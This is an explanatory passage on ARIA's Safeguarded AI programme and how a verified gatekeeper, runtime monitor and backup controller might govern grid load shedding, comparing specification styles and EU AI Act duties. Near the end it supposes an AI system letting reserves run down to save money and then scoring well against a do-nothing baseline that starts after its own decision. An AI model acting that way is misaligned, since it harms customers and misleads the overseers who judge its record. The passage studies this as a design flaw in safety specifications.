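Dalrymple was then directing a programme on this idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. It gave balancing electricity grids as one of two example uses.

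*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, includes a backup policy, a simpler controller that takes over when the verifier can't certify the main controller's next action. The backup should meet the safety specification in a wider range of situations, though it performs somewhat less well in everyday use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway doesn't make the car safe, so the backup has to bring it to a safe state. Switching off a grid's controller doesn't make the grid safe either, so its backup has to do the same.

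ARIA has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme, which included training the backup policies. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems under software control, such as grids, and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million. Smaller projects on physical systems already under way continue to their scheduled end.

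The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, rewrote its plan in May 2026 to reflect these changes, including ARIA's decision to move £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, she still lists energy dispatch as a possible use and still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together. But ARIA no longer plans the funding call that might have tested this design on a grid. The closest the new plan comes to grid work may be Dalrymple's idea of a formally verified firewall, which would protect the internet connections that power grids and other infrastructure now use.

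### A shortage of 1.6 GW and reserves of 0.9 GW

Take the earlier grid with 10 GW of load and 40 GW·s of stored energy, and suppose it has 0.9 GW of reserves that respond at once. It loses 1.6 GW of generation, which leaves it 0.7 GW short. The specification for its controller has two requirements:

- Frequency must not fall to 47.5 Hz.
- Nobody may lose their supply.

If load stays fixed and no relay acts, frequency falls at 0.44 Hz per second and reaches 47.5 Hz after 5.7 seconds. The controller has to cut 0.7 GW of load to stop the fall, so a specification that also requires it to keep everyone supplied is infeasible.

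A correct verifier would reject every option here, which is useless to a controller with less than six seconds left. The backup policy has the same 0.9 GW to work with, so the verifier would reject it too unless the backup is held to a weaker specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their example of a self-driving car, whose backup system maintains a smaller set of core requirements, possibly at several levels.

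The car is an easier case than the grid because it can usually stop at the roadside, which only makes its passengers late. A grid that is 0.7 GW short can become stable only if some customers are disconnected, so the backup's specification has to allow that outcome. This requirement is an inference from the framework, which leaves open how a backup should choose whom to harm.

Designers can also exclude the problem by assumption. Many of the proofs Dalrymple has in mind take the form "if condition A holds now, the probability of B later lies within a certain range". If A is "reserves cover the loss", a designer may well be able to prove that the controller never disconnects anyone. The proof would be valid, but it would not apply to this emergency, because here reserves don't cover the loss.

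### Four ways to write the requirement

Suppose the controller can disconnect three groups of customers. Group A draws 0.4 GW and has an outage harm score of 4, group B draws 0.4 GW and scores 12, and group C draws 0.3 GW and scores 9. These scores work like the weights in the earlier three-feeder example and are just as open to dispute.

If "nobody may lose their supply" is a **hard limit**, no action satisfies the specification, as shown above. If the designers remove that limit and keep only the frequency limit, the controller may cut A and C, B and C, or everyone, and the specification does not rank these options.

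**Penalised violations** turn the frequency requirement into a price. The controller minimises the harm score plus a penalty κ for every gigawatt of shortage that remains:

| Groups cut | Load cut | Shortage left | Harm score | Total if κ = 20 | Total if κ = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 GW | 0 | 14 | 24.5 |
| A | 0.4 GW | 0.3 GW | 4 | **10** | 14.5 |
| A and C | 0.7 GW | 0 | 13 | 13 | **13** |
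| A and B | 0.8 GW | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A, B and C | 1.1 GW | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each of the other three combinations does more harm than one of these and brings no more relief. With κ at 20, the controller cuts only group A, so that group loses power and the frequency still keeps falling. Any κ above 30 gives the right answer, so a designer might choose 35.

A well-meant correction to the harm scores can erase that margin. Suppose a health agency points out that many people in group C depend on medical equipment, and the utility raises C's score from 9 to 20. The best complete cut is now A and B, with a score of 16. But cutting A alone still totals 14.5, so the controller goes back to leaving the grid short, and κ would have to exceed 40 to restore the protection against collapse.

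**Ranked objectives** avoid this by never trading one goal against the other. The controller first finds the actions that leave the smallest shortage, then picks the least harmful of those. It cuts A and C under the old scores and A and B under the new ones, and nobody has to choose κ. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a "rulebook" of this kind, a set of ranked rules whose ranking may be incomplete. If a grid's rulebook ranks hospitals and gas compressors above ordinary customers but not against each other, it doesn't determine which to keep on when only one of the two can stay on.

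Strict ranking has a different weakness when the outcome is uncertain. Reserves can fall short, as they did in Britain in 2019. Suppose the reserves here have a 90% chance of delivering the full 0.9 GW, an 8% chance of delivering 0.8 GW and a 2% chance of delivering 0.6 GW. The cut then has to be 0.7, 0.8 or 1.0 GW, and the controller must choose before it knows which. A strict ranking that puts the risk of collapse first cuts all three groups, and would do so even if the 0.6 GW case had a probability of one in a million.

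**Chance constraints** set a permitted probability of failure instead, and the controller minimises harm within it. With the original scores:

| Permitted chance of a remaining shortage | Least harmful cut | Actual chance | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A and C | 10% | 13 |
| 5% | A and B | 2% | 16 |
| 1% | A, B and C | 0 | 25 |

The permitted probability of failure matters as much as the harm scores, and choosing it is not a purely technical decision. Lowering it from 5% to 1% disconnects another 0.3 GW of customers. If an emergency like this happens once in ten years, a 2% chance of failure means one collapse every 500 years on average. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. On this grid, that standard would allow failure in only 0.1% of emergencies, so the controller would have to cut all three groups every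 time.

A chance constraint can also be infeasible. If group A has already lost power, groups B and C together provide only 0.7 GW, so no action meets a 5% limit.

| Specification | What a proof could establish | If the requirements conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | The limits hold in every case in the model | No action passes |
| Penalised violations | No other action has a lower total cost | The controller acts, but may accept a collapse |
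| Ranked objectives | No other action does better on the top goal, or equally well with less harm | The controller acts, but may cut many people for a tiny gain in safety |
| Chance constraints | The probability of a violation stays below the limit | No action may pass |

A combination seems best for load shedding, with a chance constraint on collapse as the top rule. If no action can meet the constraint, the controller would minimize the probability of collapse. If several actions meet it, the controller would pick the one with the least weighted harm. These rules always yield an action, and they don't black out whole districts to remove a one-in-a-million risk. This is a suggestion based on the example, and neither ARIA nor a grid company has proposed it in this form. "Collapse" would also have to include overvoltage, since cutting load in Iberia pushed the voltage up.

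### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it, as Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, acknowledges. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the assumptions. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a controller that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

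(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a grid controller takes one step per second and ε is 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed probability of meeting the safety specification is 96% over an hour and 42% over a day. These are lower bounds, and many model errors do no harm, but a grid runs all year, and the bound keeps falling over that time.

Careful engineers could even disagree about whether the two requirements conflict in the example, because the answer depends on how they model load. The example assumed fixed load, but by the US estimate used earlier, load falls by 1–2% for each 1% drop in frequency. At the 1% rate, the 0.7 GW shortage would push frequency down to 46.5 Hz before load and generation balanced, far below the limit. At the 2% rate, they would balance at 48.25 Hz, and the grid would survive without cutting any load, provided no relay acted as frequency fell.

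The framework handles such doubts by erring on the side of caution, which Dalrymple and colleagues call conservative over-approximation. In most engineering, caution makes a system more expensive or reduces its performance, but here it leaves more people without electricity. To keep frequency from falling below 49.0 Hz, the controller has to cut 0.7 GW if load does not respond, about 0.5 GW if it responds at 1%, and about 0.3 GW if it responds at 2%. A proof that assumes no response holds in all three cases, but a controller based on it disconnects more than twice as many customers as necessary in the third.

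A runtime monitor can compare the model with live measurements and switch to the backup when they diverge. This works for errors that develop slowly, such as a wrong demand forecast. Switching in time would have been much harder in South Australia in 2016, where the error in the wind farm models became apparent only seconds before the blackout.

A proof also cannot establish that the harm scores are correct. If group C's score should have been 20, a controller that cuts A and C has provably minimised a total calculated from an incorrect score.

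### Harm compared with doing nothing

One way to avoid an infeasible rule is to count only the harm that the AI adds. Dalrymple offers an example: a limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. In symbols, roughly:

P(harmed when the controller acts, and unharmed if it had done nothing) ≤ p

The do-nothing comparison holds everything else fixed, including the weather, equipment failures and how customers behave. Ammann kept it in the 2026 version of the plan. The application to load shedding below is an extension of the example, not ARIA's own analysis.

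Even when a grid's operators do nothing, its reserves respond, and if frequency still falls, the under-frequency relays start to disconnect feeders. Suppose the 10 GW grid has the four 0.5 GW relay blocks described earlier, and its load consists of households drawing 1 kW each. With a shortage of 0.7 GW and fixed load, the first block disconnects about 2.5 seconds after the loss. That leaves 0.2 GW uncovered, so the second block disconnects about a second later. Together, the two blocks cut power to a million households, although disconnecting 700,000 would have covered the shortage.

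The specification counts no harm when the controller cuts power to a household on a feeder in the first relay block, because that household would have lost power anyway. It counts the full harm for a household on a feeder outside all the blocks, which would have stayed supplied.

| What the controller does | Households without power | Counted as harmed | Spared by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
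| Nothing; the relays act | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts 700,000 households in the first two relay blocks | 700,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Cuts every household in those two blocks | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts 700,000 households outside the relay blocks | 700,000 | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |

The comparison usefully stops an AI system from shifting harm onto people who would otherwise have been safe, which matches a common view of responsibility. A household has a real complaint if a computer cuts its power when the old relays would not have.

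But the table also shows two odd results. Cutting a million households passes, just as cutting 700,000 does, so the rule gives the controller no reason to spare anyone. And the last row fails even though 300,000 fewer households lose power than if the controller had done nothing. It would fail even if the controller chose other feeders because the relay blocks were full of people on ventilators. Read literally, the rule limits the probability that *anyone* suffers added harm, so adding harm to one household violates it just as adding harm to 700,000 does.

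A specification that measures harm against doing nothing can always be satisfied, because doing nothing passes by construction. On its own, though, it includes no duty to prevent harm that would happen anyway. On a grid whose relays don't work, doing nothing blacks out everyone, so no cut of any size or pattern counts as added harm, and neither does letting the grid collapse. This case suggests why developers would have to define success at the task separately from safety, as Dalrymple wants them to.

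A yes-or-no definition of harm also ignores how long an outage lasts. Under the relays, the first household might have lost power for 45 minutes, like the customers in Britain in 2019. If the controller cuts its power for six hours instead, the controller has done no harm under that definition, because the household would have lost power either way. The specification would need to compare how much each person suffers, hour by hour.

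The starting time of the "do nothing" baseline also matters. Suppose the same AI system had been running the grid all day and, to save money, let the reserves fall to 0.9 GW an hour before the failure. If the baseline starts at the failure, it treats the shortage as a given, and the system's response looks better because it is compared with a bad situation the system created. Starting the baseline that morning counts the shortage as the system's doing. Designers who use such a baseline should start it before the system's first relevant decision, although the comparison needs more guesswork the earlier it starts.

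The baseline is also a human design. Engineers chose 49.0 Hz, and network companies assigned feeders to blocks, sometimes decades ago and without consulting residents. If a company moves the second household's feeder into the first block, cutting that household no longer counts as harm, although nothing about the AI system or the household has changed. An AI system that uses this baseline also adopts the old shedding order. A better baseline might be the published priority list or the least harmful cut that a conventional scheme could have made, since either would at least be an explicit choice.

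### Where the comparison with grids breaks down

Grids are close to a best case for this kind of specification. Dalrymple wanted early applications in fields with settled science, good measurements, predictable behaviour and existing controllers to compare with. A grid largely meets these criteria, at least for frequency, because a one-line formula describes how it falls.

Because the relays work independently of the AI system, "doing nothing" has a definite meaning and a bad decision can do only limited damage. Several countries have public rules on who keeps their power, which a designer can copy into the ranking. Grids also fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. South Australia's four similar separations, for example, showed engineers that falling inertia had changed the outcome.

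Many other uses of AI lack some or all of this. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, so the world model would have to cover a great deal of human life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. No device detects bad advice automatically, as a relay detects a fault. A medical system has clearer outcomes, but its world model has to describe the human body, which engineers did not build and do not fully understand. For risks without precedent, there are no past failures from which to estimate a probability.

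If engineers and regulators struggle to agree on a ranking of harms for electricity, even with all these advantages, it will probably be harder to agree on one in almost any other field.

### Who answers for the ranking

Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a benefit, because outsiders can read and challenge a written specification in a way they can't with a neural network. ARIA set aside part of its programme for methods that would let the people affected deliberate about acceptable risks. Ammann considers it an open question how such choices can be legitimate in those people's eyes.

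For load shedding, the existing division of labour suggests who should set each part of the specification, though this is again an inference. Grid operators can set the frequency limits, because these depend on equipment. A regulator should set the permitted probability of collapse, because it is a trade-off between rare disasters and more frequent cuts. In Britain, a regulator is already responsible for the similar trade-off over reserves. Whoever writes the public priority list should set the harm scores and exemptions. The AI developer should choose none of these, but should have to show that the controller follows them.

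The European Union's AI Act addresses accountability by regulating the product. It classifies AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk, and sets requirements for such systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. No human can oversee a cut that takes place within two seconds, so people would have to oversee an emergency controller mainly by approving its specification beforehand and examining its records afterwards.

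In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) add that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that systems solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation have no safety function.

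An AI system that disconnects feeders to prevent a collapse would very probably qualify on both grounds. One that only recommends which feeders to cut is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on its draft guidelines, treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. But it excludes systems that detect anomalies for a human operator to check, warn the control room of an impending outage, or forecast grid imbalances, though it accepts that a faulty forecast can affect stability. A company could reasonably classify its own advisory tool either way, and has an incentive to call it optimisation to avoid the high-risk category.

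According to the law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (McCann FitzGerald, 2026), the draft also limits this high-risk category to systems used by organisations that a government has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one network company and not at another.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026. A system already in use before the December 2027 deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Neither the definition nor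 the examples settle who should lose power first, so a controller could meet all these duties and still follow a ranking that no public body has approved.
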